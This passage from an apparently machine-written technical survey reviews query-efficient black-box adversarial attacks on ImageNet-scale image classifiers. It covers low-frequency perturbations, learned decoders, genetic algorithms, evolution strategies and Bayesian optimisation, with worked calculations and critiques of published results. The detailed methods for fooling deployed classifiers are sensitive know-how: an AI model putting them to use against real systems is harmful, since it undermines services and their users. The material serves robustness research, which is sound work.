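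### Why coarse perturbations fool classifiers

Enlarging a small grid produces a perturbation that changes slowly across the image, or in other words has mostly low spatial frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested whether such perturbations are unusually effective. They used the discrete cosine transform, the basis of JPEG compression, which writes each colour channel as a weighted sum of waves. In one dimension, wave j on an image w pixels wide has the value

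cos(π(i + ½)j/w)

at pixel i, so a small j means a long wave. The attacker keeps only the waves with j below r·w in each direction and sets the other weights to zero. For ResNet-50 with r = 1/8, this leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values, or 1/64 of the original number.

In their first test, they added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images, without any search, and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its answer. Noise over all frequencies changed the answer least often, and noise restricted to about the lowest eighth of frequencies in each image dimension changed it most often. Directions that fool the network are evidently denser at low frequencies. The proposed explanation is that networks learn to respond to low frequencies because most of the recognisable content of photographs lies there, which is also why JPEG can discard much of the rest.

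The restriction has a price in distortion, which Guo, Frank and Weinberger measured by giving Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack the same limits:

| r | Search dimension | Success rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

At r = 1/8, the attack still always succeeds, but the squared error is 2.5 times as large, which makes the perturbation about 1.6 times as long. With 147 values, the attack fails on nearly half the images.

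These figures also give a rough estimate of s. If the loss were linear, the smallest squared perturbation that crosses the boundary would be inversely proportional to the squared gradient available. At r = 1/8, the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies would then contain 0.278/0.694, or 40%, of the squared gradient, and the gain s · d/d′ would be about 26. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only an indication, but it is far above the gain of 1 that a random subspace would give.

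The saving was smaller in actual query attacks. Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted the noise in NES to r = 1/2, a quarter of the dimensions, and ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03. The median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, a factor of 1.8, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. This fits the square-root rule for steps of fixed length, which allows a factor of at most 2 here. Under that rule, smaller values of r should save more queries, but they found that the choice of r made little difference to NES.

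Label-only attacks gained more. The boundary attack, which moves in random steps, rejects any step that restores the correct label. It rejects fewer steps when the noise is low-frequency, and the median number of queries needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

How well a perturbation works depends on which frequencies it uses, not just how many. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared low frequencies with equally many middle, high and randomly chosen ones, and the low frequencies always gave the highest success rates. Perturbations shrunk and re-enlarged by bilinear resizing behaved the same way, which ties the result directly to AutoZOOM's simpler decoder. The attacks used gradients or transfer from other models, so the experiments show which directions are effective but not how many queries it takes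 to find them. The effect did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and lack the range of frequencies found in larger photographs. That may be why dimension reduction saved AutoZOOM so few queries there.

### Choosing the decoder and the size of the grid

Shukla and colleagues compared five decoders on 1,000 MNIST digits, using Bayesian optimisation to search. Three were resizing rules (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic). The other two, an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, were learned. A variational autoencoder learns a smoother space of codes, from which it can also generate new images. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies each grid value into a square block, performed about as well as the variational autoencoder, and both beat the other three. Only the variational autoencoder needed a large training set.

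The test was somewhat unfavourable to the learned decoders. With resizing, the attack searched for a perturbation to add to the original, as AutoZOOM does, but with an autoencoder it searched for the whole altered image, so the decoder also had to reproduce the digit accurately. Results on digits also may not hold for photographs.

One reason to prefer blocks in ℓ∞ attacks is that a block pattern can change every pixel value by the full limit ε, while a smooth wave reaches the limit only at its peaks. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses blocks, made by nearest-neighbour resizing, under an ℓ∞ bound and low-frequency waves under an ℓ2 bound.

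In the MNIST experiments, a grid of nine values was too coarse to express many successful perturbations, but searching all 784 pixel values was slower than searching a reduced grid. *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) attacked five CIFAR-10 images with nine targets each, using bilinear grids from 6 × 6 × 3 to 18 × 18 × 3, and found that the size with the highest success rate differed between images. The best size could also differ between targets for the same image. For one photograph of an aeroplane, a grid of 8 × 8 × 3 took the fewest queries for two of the four targets examined, while other sizes took fewer for the remaining two.

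An attacker can choose the grid size during the attack. Ru and colleagues convert past queries to each candidate grid, fit a statistical model for each, and keep the size whose model best explains the observed scores. This needs no extra queries, and in their CIFAR-10 test with a budget of 1,000 queries, it raised the success rate from 72% to 87%. For the boundary attack, Guo, Frank and Weinberger instead start several runs at four values of r and stop the less successful half every 500 iterations, which uses queries on runs that are then abandoned.

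### Decoders that learn from substitute models

An autoencoder trained to rebuild photographs never receives any information about what fools a classifier. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, train the decoder for that purpose. Their attack, TREMBA, begins with an encoder E that turns the image into a short code z, which has 1,568 values for a 224 × 224 image. The decoder turns the code into a perturbation

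δ = ε · tanh(D(z)).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays within the ℓ∞ bound. Huang and Zhang train the encoder and decoder so that x + δ fools four substitute models (VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet), whose gradients they can compute. The attack on the target then starts from z = E(x) and runs NES on z, with 20 queries per step.

TREMBA was trained on 49,000 ImageNet images and tested on images from the remaining 1,000, with "tench" (a fish) as the target class. With a perturbation bound of 0.03125 and a budget of 50,000 queries, it averaged between 853 and 1,210 queries on four networks and succeeded on 96–99% of images. NES on the full image averaged between 10,276 and 14,418 queries. These averages include a penalty for failures.

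Some of this gain comes from having substitute models. To measure that part, Huang and Zhang started NES from a perturbation that already fooled the substitutes and then searched the full image. This took between 6,854 and 9,375 queries, so most of TREMBA's reduction in queries comes from searching in the learned space. VGG-19 and ResNet-34 have architectures similar to two of the substitutes, but TREMBA did almost as well on DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2.

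The dimension alone doesn't explain the result, because a smaller space doesn't help if it leaves out the perturbations that work. In the same experiments, AutoZOOM's autoencoder did worse than NES, which searched the full image. When Huang and Zhang replaced the autoencoder with one that had only 512 code values, the success rate in untargeted attacks fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72%.

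For untargeted attacks under the same bound, TREMBA's mean was between 61 and 183 queries. With a bound of 0.05, it was between 8 and 27, because the first perturbation often succeeded and counted as one query. TREMBA assumes an attacker with far more resources than AutoZOOM does. It needs several trained classifiers for similar classes and tens of thousands of images. It also needs a separate encoder and decoder for every target class, so the usual ImageNet experiment with random targets could require up to 1,000 such pairs.

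### Learned spaces in 2025 and 2026

*GSBAᴷ* (2025), a score-based attack that tries to control the classifier's top few classes, still draws its noise from a fixed low-frequency space, with 9,408 values for a 224 × 224 image. Like TREMBA, *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains a generator, using pairs of clean and adversarial images made with white-box attacks on substitute models.

Other recent work searches the codes of general image models. If the decoder has to produce the entire altered image, its reconstruction errors count as distortion, and there may be no successful image close to the original among its possible outputs. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the first problem by submitting

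x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀),

where G is the decoder of an autoencoder trained on ImageNet and z₀ is the code of the original image. At z = z₀ the two decoded images cancel, so the search starts from the original exactly, however blurred the reconstruction may be.

Khine and colleagues also argue that using differences doubles the available dimensions from k to 2k. Their proof gives 2k as an upper limit for differences between *any* two decoded images. An attack on one photograph fixes z₀ and varies only z, so the search still has at most k dimensions.

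Their attack uses only the predicted label, and they measure image quality at fixed query budgets rather than the number of queries needed to succeed. After 5,000 queries in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the mean structural similarity to the original image was 0.906 (1 means identical), compared with 0.581 for the best of four attacks that search pixel values directly. But to find a starting point, they sometimes adjust the code with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. An attacker who sees only labels couldn't compute those gradients on the target model and would need a substitute.

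*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* uses the codes of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and needs no substitute model. The attack alters the code at six points near the end of generation, with 60 or 120 queries at each, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image. Across eleven undefended ImageNet classifiers, the best of the six query methods reduced average accuracy to 21.3% with the 360-query limit and 12.1% with the 720-query limit. Changing one code value at a time left accuracy at 70.8% even with 720 queries. The attack limits each change to the code but not how far pixel values can change, so its query counts aren't comparable with those of AutoZOOM or TREMBA.

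## Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm picks the attack's next queries by breeding new candidates from the better ones in its population, without estimating gradients. The best-known example for ImageNet is GenAttack, in which Alzantot and colleagues use a population of six.

### GenAttack step by step

The attacker fixes a target class t and an ℓ∞ bound ε, then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw six random perturbations, with every value between −ε and ε.
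2. Add each perturbation to the original image and submit the six results. If p is the probability of the target class, the member's fitness is F = log p − log(1 − p), the log odds of the target. The attack ends if the classifier predicts t for any of the six.
3. Copy the fittest member, called the elite, into the next generation unchanged.
4. For each of the five remaining places, draw two parents at random. The chance of drawing member i is the softmax sᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Fⱼ/τ).
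5. Cross the parents over, taking each value of the child from one parent or the other at random. The fitter parent should be the likelier source.
6. Mutate the child. Each value has a probability ρ of changing by a random amount between −αε and αε.
7. Clip any value that now exceeds the bound, and return to step 2.

The temperature τ controls how strongly selection favours fitter members. The code that Alzantot and colleagues released uses 0.3 by default, so a member with twice the odds of another is about ten times as likely to become a parent.

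The code differs from the published description in some details. With the recommended ImageNet settings, only about a tenth of the values start with any noise, but every value mutates in each of the first ten generations. The code also clips the image it submits but not the stored perturbation, so the stored values can drift past the bound.

### One generation in numbers

Suppose the six members, labelled A to F, give the target class these probabilities:

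| Member | Target probability | Fitness | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | −4.18 | 42.1% |
| B | 0.012 | −4.41 | 19.8% |
| C | 0.011 | −4.50 | 14.8% |
| D | 0.010 | −4.60 | 10.7% |
| E | 0.009 | −4.70 | 7.5% |
| F | 0.008 | −4.82 | 5.1% |

A goes straight into the next generation. Say the first draw picks A and C as parents, and let each perturbation have only four values, with ε = 0.05:

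- A: 0.03, −0.02, 0.05, 0.01
- C: −0.04, −0.05, 0.02, 0.03

In the released code, each value comes from A with probability 0.421/(0.421 + 0.148), or 74%. If the child takes its first three values from A and the last from C, it starts as 0.03, −0.02, 0.05, 0.03. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, about half of its values then change by up to 0.02. If the third rises by 0.01 to 0.06 and the fourth falls by 0.015, clipping returns the third to 0.05, and the finished child is 0.03, −0.02, 0.05, 0.015.

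Four more children complete the generation. Its best fitness can't be lower than A's, because A is still in it. About a quarter of the draws pick the same member twice. Crossover then does nothing, and the child is a mutated copy of that member.

The logarithm strongly affects selection. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), a reimplementation of GenAttack, omits it and subtracts the other classes' total probability from the target's. With the same temperature and the probabilities in the table, A's chance per draw would be 17.1% and F's 16.4%, so selection would barely favor A over F.

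### The printed crossover formula

The GenAttack paper gives the probability of taking a value from the first parent as

F₁ / (F₁ + F₂).

This works when both fitness values are positive, but they never are during a search, because the attack has already succeeded by the time the log odds turn positive. With two negative values, the ratio gives the larger share to the *less* fit parent. In the example, A would supply 48% of the values instead of 74%. For parents with fitness −1 and −4, the fitter one would supply only 20%.

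The released code uses the selection probabilities instead:

s₁ / (s₁ + s₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F₁ − F₂)/τ)).

This depends only on the difference in fitness, so it also works when fitness is negative. A parent with fitness −1 would supply more than 99.9% of the values when crossed with one at −4. Huawei uses the same rule, so the ratio in the paper looks like a mistake in the write-up. Implementing the printed ratio would probably make the attack slower, though selection and the elite would still move the population toward higher fitness.

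### What a generation costs

GenAttack has a population of six, but its released code counts only five queries per generation after the first. The code runs the elite through the network again with the other five members but leaves it out of the count, since an attacker could reuse its score from the previous generation. A run of G generations therefore counts as 5G + 1 queries, and GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries on Inception-v3 corresponds to exactly 2,216 generations, rather than the roughly 1,850 that six queries per generation would give. Huawei's version counts all six members every time, so the same run would come to 13,296 queries.

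A larger population explores more per generation, so it needs fewer generations, but each generation takes more queries. Alzantot and colleagues measured the mean number of queries and generations on 20 images and chose a population of six as a reasonable balance, which may not be the size that needs the fewest queries. For an attacker who pays per query, the number of generations matters mainly when the service can process a generation in parallel, because it then affects how long the attack takes. Twenty images is also a small sample for choosing a population size, given how much query counts vary in these attacks.

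### Smaller mutations and a smaller grid

Large mutations help early on, when almost any direction is worth trying. Later they are more likely to spoil a good candidate. GenAttack therefore lowers both the mutation rate and the mutation range each time progress stalls. After k plateaus,

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ).

The range reaches its minimum after 10 plateaus and the rate after 16. In the paper, a plateau is 100 consecutive generations without an improvement in the elite's fitness. The code instead tracks the gap between the target's probability and the highest class probability. A plateau then requires more than 300 generations without improvement while that gap exceeds 0.4, and more than 100 once it is smaller. If the 300-generation threshold applied throughout, a median attack would have time for only seven plateaus and end with a mutation rate of about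 0.24, well above the minimum.

GenAttack also evolves the perturbation on a smaller grid and enlarges it by bilinear resizing, which saves queries because networks are sensitive to coarse patterns. The paper gives the reduced dimension as d′ = 96, but in the code 96 is the side length of the grid, so the search covers 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 values. That is about a tenth of the 268,203 values in the full image and nine times as many as AutoZOOM uses.

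Alzantot and colleagues tested these changes on Inception-v3 using 100 correctly classified images, with a random target for each, ε = 0.05 and a budget of a million queries. Together, resizing and decay cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081, a factor of 8.8. Every attack succeeded both with and without the changes.

The experiment did not test the two changes separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. Resizing alone seems unlikely to account for the whole reduction in queries. For gradient estimators, a 9.7-fold reduction in dimension can cut the number of queries by at most a factor of 9.7, and only about 3.1 when every step has the same length. Selection works differently, but it has the same difficulty finding useful directions among many.

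The two versions may also differ in how much they mutate. In the example commands published with the code, the plain version changes 0.5% of the values at a time, or about 1,340. The improved version starts its decay schedule by changing half of the grid, about 13,800 values, each affecting a patch of roughly 3 × 3 pixels. On the one image shown, a squirrel that the attack gets classified as a parking meter, the plain version took 74,171 queries and the improved one took 11,696. If the 100-image test used the same settings, part of the improvement came from larger mutations rather than from resizing or decay as such.

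### What selection learns and what it wastes

In a genetic algorithm, the attacker scores each perturbation at its actual size, so the fitness includes any effects that appear only when many pixels change together. The elite, the highest-scoring perturbation in each generation, is therefore always one that the attacker has tested. With a gradient estimate, the attacker predicts the effect of a small change and then takes a larger step, for which the prediction may not hold.

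The changes are also large enough to survive in an ordinary image file. GenAttack's mutations can initially change a pixel by up to 0.02, or about five brightness steps, and this limit never falls below 0.0075, or about two steps, whereas ZOO has to measure differences over a fortieth of a step. Alzantot and colleagues also stress that GenAttack doesn't need the classifier to have a useful gradient. This matters less for undefended networks, because their gradients are usually informative.

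In principle, a population can also preserve several partial solutions and combine them through crossover, but a population of six probably doesn't preserve them for long. If one member leads the other five by one unit of fitness, it has an 85% chance of being selected in each draw, and about 72% of the children have it as both parents. GenAttack is then close to a random search around one candidate, with five attempts per round. Alzantot and colleagues did not test the attack without crossover, so crossover's contribution is unknown.

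Genetic algorithms waste queries mainly on changes that fail. If a small change lowers the target class's score, the opposite change would probably raise it. A gradient estimator uses this by reversing the direction, while a genetic algorithm usually discards the child.

If an attack tries five random changes of equal length and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, keeping the best one improves the score by an average of 1.16 times the typical effect of a single change. Adding all five, each weighted by its measured effect and with harmful ones reversed, gives about 2.1 times the typical effect for a step of the same length. Crossover between good children recovers some of the difference, but the estimate is still consistent with plain GenAttack needing over eight times NES's median of 11,550 queries when both searched the full image.

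### Untargeted attacks with POBA-GA

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) uses a genetic algorithm with a population of 50, mainly for untargeted attacks. Until the attack first fools the classifier, the fitness is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class. After that, the attack continues in order to shrink the perturbation, and the fitness also subtracts a penalty for the perturbation's size.

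On 250 ImageNet images, the results were:

| Network | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Mean queries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95% | 471 | 3,573 |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 492 | 3,614 |
| VGG-19 | 96% | 536 | 3,786 |

The first success takes only about ten generations, and evolution may contribute little to it. Under the mutation rule as printed, each child has a 0.1% chance of mutating, so 500 queries would produce about 0.5 mutations on average. Almost all the variety comes from the starting noise, which crossover recombines using random masks.

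Several details make POBA-GA's query counts hard to use. The attack limits the size of the starting noise but sets no fixed ℓ∞ bound, and the images come from ImageNet64, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The paper's background section also describes a starting population that includes examples from white-box attacks, while its description of the method uses only random noise. If the experiments used white-box examples, the counts would not be black-box counts.

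POBA-GA's selection formula has the same sign problem as GenAttack's crossover formula. It divides each member's fitness by the population's total fitness, and all fitness values are negative before the first success. A member with fitness −0.8 would therefore be four times as likely to be selected as a better one with fitness −0.2. The attack then keeps the best 50 of the combined parents and children, which would limit the damage.

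### Evolution strategies with tiles

Evolution strategies adapt the distribution they draw candidates from, instead of crossing members of a population. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) uses several of them to attack Inception-v3, with square tiles to reduce the dimension, as in Bandits-TD.

The simplest evolutionary method is the (1+1) strategy, a random search that keeps one candidate perturbation. At each step it adds random noise of scale σ to the perturbation and keeps the result if it is at least as good. It doubles σ after a success and divides it by 2^(1/4) after a failure, so σ stays steady when one attempt in five succeeds. Meunier and colleagues draw the noise from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large changes.

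Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) draws a group of candidates from a Gaussian distribution and ranks them. It then moves the centre towards the best ones and reshapes the distribution to make directions that worked before more likely. CMA therefore keeps some information about how successful candidates differed from the centre, which GenAttack's selection discards. The full version learns how every pair of values should vary together, which is slow to compute in high dimensions, while the diagonal version learns only a separate scale for each value.

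Most variants search over ε · tanh(v), which can take any value inside the bound. The "corners" variant learns the probability of each tile being +ε or −ε. The table gives results for ε = 0.05 and the 50-tile setting. The untargeted test used 10,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries, and the targeted test used 1,000 images and a budget of 100,000 queries.

| Strategy | Untargeted mean / median | Success | Targeted mean / median | Success |
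|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1) | 510 / 63 | 97.3% | 9,789 / 6,049 | 83.2% |
| Diagonal CMA | 623 / 191 | 98.7% | 6,768 / 3,797 | 94.0% |
| Full CMA | 630 / 259 | 99.2% | 6,662 / 4,692 | 100% |
| Diagonal CMA, corners | 485 / 38 | 97.4% | 8,957 / 4,619 | 64.2% |

The best strategy depends on whether the attack is targeted. In untargeted attacks, the corners variant fools the classifier on half the images within a few dozen queries, and its median falls to 20 queries with 30 tiles. In targeted attacks, it fails on more than a third of the images. Full CMA has the highest median query count of the four in the untargeted test, but it is the only one that always succeeds in the targeted test. Meunier and colleagues attribute this to the greater precision that targeted attacks need.

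The median query counts for untargeted attacks are very low in large part because of the tiles. Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern, with each tile set to +ε or −ε, often fools an ImageNet network by itself. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks they tested. Inception-v3 was more resistant than ResNet-50 or VGG-16. An evolution strategy's first queries are close to random search, so many images are misclassified before the strategy has adapted.

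The choice of loss also affected the number of queries. The results above use the log probability of the true class. When Meunier and colleagues instead used the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true class, the mean number of queries for untargeted attacks fell from 630 to 491 for full CMA and from 510 to 347 for the (1+1) strategy, with slightly higher success rates. These reductions are larger than most of the differences between strategies, although Meunier and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar.

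### Evolutionary attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have tried other population methods, often on smaller images. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tests a method that moves a group of candidates towards a weighted average of their positions, with added noise. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, it needed fewer queries than NES or diagonal CMA. The search covered all 3,072 pixel values directly, which would be much harder at ImageNet size. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves the input codes of an image generator and reaches success rates of up to 75% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

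*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compares a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution (which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones) and two other population methods. The attacks target a CIFAR-10 classifier and an ImageNet ResNet-18, using a population of 500 for up to 500 generations, or as many as 250,000 queries per run. The initial population alone takes 500 queries, more than the median for a whole untargeted attack by any strategy in the table above.

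In their query column, several methods have a mean first success of exactly 1.0, with no variation, for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01. These values are probably generations rather than queries, since it would be odd for the first candidate to succeed every time. Either way, the successes came from the random starting population, before any evolution.

Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that the attack is a global optimisation problem with many separate local optima, which would favour population methods. Their evidence is that a local search run from many random seeds finds different perturbations. But this would also happen with a linear two-class classifier, where there are no separate optima. Their search changes random pixel values until the label flips and then trims each change, so different seeds would stop at different points on the same flat boundary.

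## Bayesian optimisation

With Bayesian optimisation, the attacker chooses each query using the scores from all earlier ones, including those a genetic algorithm would discard. The method works best when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money and there are few values to vary. Black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers fit the first condition well, but an image has far too many pixel values to fit the second.

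### The loop

1. Submit a few random perturbations, usually five or ten, and record a score for each, such as the margin M between the strongest wrong class and the true class.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far. For any untried perturbation, this statistical model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation.
3. Find the perturbation with the highest value of an acquisition function, a formula that rates how worthwhile each possible query would be.
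4. Query the classifier. If the perturbation doesn't fool it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 run on the attacker's own computer, so each round costs one query.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar perturbations get similar scores. Its kernel k sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The usual choice in attacks is the Matérn 5/2 kernel,

k(δ, δ′) = θ² · (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5·r),

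where r is the distance between the two perturbations divided by a length scale. After n queries with scores y, centred on zero, the prediction for an untried δ is a normal distribution with

μ(δ) = aᵀK⁻¹y and σ²(δ) = k(δ, δ) − aᵀK⁻¹a.

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between past queries, and a is the vector of kernel values between δ and each past query.

With θ = 1 and a single past query that scored y₁, a perturbation one length scale away has a predicted score of 0.52·y₁ and a standard deviation of 0.85. At three length scales, the prediction is 0.03·y₁ and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, its value before any query.

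The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement. If y* is the best score so far,

EI(δ) = (μ − y*)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (μ − y*)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. This is the average amount by which the new score will beat y*, counting a worse score as zero.

Suppose the best score is 0 and the attacker is considering two perturbations:

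| Candidate | Mean | Deviation | Chance of beating 0 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 1 | 31% | −0.5 × 0.309 + 1 × 0.352 = 0.20 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.2 | 31% | −0.1 × 0.309 + 0.2 × 0.352 = 0.04 |

The attacker tries A, despite its lower predicted score, because it could turn out much better. If the classifier were fooled at a score of 0, A and B would be equally likely to end the attack, and the size of the improvement would not matter. Expected improvement is designed to find the best possible value, but an attacker only needs to cross a threshold.

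The choice of acquisition function seems to matter little. Shukla and colleagues also tried the probability of improvement, the upper confidence bound (μ plus a multiple of σ) and the posterior mean, and all worked about as well. The posterior mean ignores uncertainty, so deliberate exploration can't have contributed much to their results.

### Why 268,203 dimensions are a problem

People usually apply Gaussian-process optimisation to problems with at most about 20 variables, as Ru and colleagues note. One of the first Bayesian attacks, in 2017, targeted a spam filter with 57 input features.

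Bayesian optimisation struggles in high dimensions in large part because random perturbations are so far apart. If each value of a perturbation varies between −1 and 1, in units of ε, two random perturbations with 20 values are typically about 3.7 apart, while two with 268,203 values are about 423 apart. With a length scale of 2, the typical correlation is 0.18 in the small space and effectively zero in the large one. In the large space, the model would therefore give nearly every untried perturbation the same prediction, and the attacker would be choosing at random.

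A longer length scale solves the distance problem, but the model still lacks information about most directions. With one length scale for all values, the slope of the predicted mean at any point depends only on the directions from there to past queries, so 200 queries can reveal slopes in at most 200 directions. Shukla and colleagues give each value its own length scale, which on the full image would mean fitting 268,205 settings to a few dozen scores. Maximising the acquisition function is also hard because the computation needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with dimension.

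Bayesian optimisation can work on the full image, although Shukla and colleagues call such a search practically infeasible. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) searched over all the pixel values of Inception-v3's input. They used an initial length scale of √d, where d is the number of dimensions, which gives two random perturbations a correlation of about 0.63 whatever the value of d. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 89.2% of images within 1,000 queries, with a mean of 169 queries. With a reduced search space, it succeeded on 94.1%, with a mean of 104.

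That result fits a broader change in how researchers view standard Bayesian optimisation in high dimensions. Suwandi and Yin (2026) report in *GRAPE* that recent work has found the standard method surprisingly competitive on some high-dimensional problems when the kernel and length scales are suitable. The results depend heavily on the problem and on the initial settings.

### Smaller grids and additive models

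Ru and colleagues reduce the search for ImageNet to a grid of 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 values, which they enlarge by bilinear resizing in two stages. This is still far more than a standard Gaussian process handles well, so they also use an additive model. It splits the grid values into 27 groups of 256 and assumes that the score is a sum of 27 functions, one for each group:

y(δ) = y₁(δ₁) + y₂(δ₂) + … + y₂₇(δ₂₇).

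The attacker maximises the acquisition function separately for each group and combines the results into one perturbation, which takes one query to test. However, this grouping means the model can't represent interactions between values in different groups.

In a test on seven MNIST digits, the median number of queries with a standard Gaussian process rose from 53 on a 14 × 14 grid to 201 on the full 28 × 28 image. With the additive model, it rose only from 34 to 57.

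Because the best way to group the values isn't known in advance, Ru and colleagues draw 20 random groupings every 40 queries and keep the one that best fits the scores so far. On CIFAR-10, 94% of attacks succeeded with this method, against 87% when they grouped values by how much they had recently changed. They did not compare it with a single random grouping, so the benefit of choosing among 20 is unclear.

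The same criterion lets the attack choose the grid size d′ from past queries. It is the log marginal likelihood,

log p(y) = −½·yᵀK⁻¹y − ½·log|K| − (n/2)·log 2π.

The first term penalises a model under which the observed scores would be improbable, and the second penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost any scores. For ImageNet, the candidate grids range from 6 × 6 × 3 to 60 × 60 × 3. In the targeted test, however, the additive model on a fixed grid did better than the method that learns d′.

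Shukla and colleagues instead make the grid small enough for a standard Gaussian process. They tried ten shapes with between 48 and 972 values, and enlarged them by nearest-neighbour resizing. The largest, 18 × 18 × 3, has only 0.36% as many values as an Inception-v3 image, and each value controls a block about 17 pixels wide. Some shapes apply the same pattern to all three colour channels. Using separate patterns for each channel worked much better on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but made no difference on Inception-v3. They chose the settings on a small validation set, and the attack's query counts exclude the queries used for this tuning.

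### The test with 200 queries

Shukla and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. They compared their method, Bayes-Attack, with NES, Bandits-TD and the combinatorial search method Parsimonious. Each cell gives the success rate within 200 queries, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 |
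|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.20%; 152 / 200 | 20.27%; 152 / 200 | 16.41%; 152 / 200 |
| Bandits-TD | 56.59%; 44 / 20 | 66.44%; 40 / 16 | 62.10%; 45 / 20 |
| Parsimonious | 72.26%; 79 / 73 | 70.75%; 80 / 73 | 60.16%; 84 / 74 |
| Bayes-Attack | 74.16%; 17 / 6 | 81.60%; 13 / 6 | 62.95%; 22 / 6 |

The NES result is weak evidence about gradient estimation in general, because NES made its queries in batches of 100 and so could take only two steps.

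On ResNet-50, Bayes-Attack's mean query count was 78% lower than Parsimonious's, and its success rate was less than two percentage points higher. But those means exclude failed attacks, which used the whole budget. Counting each failure as 200 queries gives averages of about 64 for Bayes-Attack, 113 for Parsimonious and 112 for Bandits-TD. Bayes-Attack's average is then 43% lower than Parsimonious's.

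Bayes-Attack also lost its advantage above 1,000 queries, where Parsimonious and Bandits-TD both had higher success rates. The coarse grid probably contributes to this.

### Why the median is six

In the algorithm as printed, the attacker makes five random queries, fits the Gaussian process and only then starts checking for success, so no attack can finish in fewer than six queries. A median of six means that at least half of the successful attacks ended on the first query chosen using the Gaussian process. On ResNet-50, that is at least 37% of all attacked images.

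Random block patterns often fool classifiers by themselves, as Meunier and colleagues found. This explains early successes better than the Bayesian model does, because five scores provide little information about a space of several hundred values. Shukla and colleagues draw the starting values from a standard normal distribution and clip the enlarged perturbation to ±0.05. If implemented as described, this puts 96% of the values exactly at the limit, so the five starting perturbations are almost entirely random patterns of +ε and −ε.

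The 37% gives a rough idea of how often a single random pattern fools the classifier. If the sixth query was no better than another random pattern, a random pattern works on at least 37% of images. But the model may have proposed something close to the best of the first five. If the sixth query succeeded exactly when one of those five would have, the average chance per pattern could be as low as 9%. It would be higher if some images were much easier to attack than others.

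The Gaussian process may still help a lot in the later queries. Successful attacks took a median of six queries and a mean of 17, so some must have taken considerably more. Bayes-Attack needs to be compared with random patterns on the same grid and with the same query budget, which the published experiment doesn't do.

### A control with random patterns

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, did run such a comparison, with a different family of patterns. They used Perlin noise, which computer artists use to generate natural-looking textures. Perlin noise interpolates between random slopes at the points of a grid, and a sine function then turns the result into bands. Four numbers control the pattern: two wavelengths, the number of layers of detail and the frequency of the sine.

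In a first test on 5,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ bound ε of 16/255 (about 0.063), the median random Perlin pattern left Inception-v3 wrong on 57.7% of the images, compared with 27.0% for independent noise of +ε or −ε at each pixel value. If the 22.3% of images that the model mislabels without added noise all stay wrong, a typical Perlin pattern fools it on about 46% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, and pixel noise on about 6%.

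Co and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the four numbers for each image, using only correctly classified images. They tested Bayesian optimisation, random choice and L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that they used with finite-difference gradients. They also ran Bandits-TD, which doesn't use Perlin patterns.

| Attack | Query limit | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
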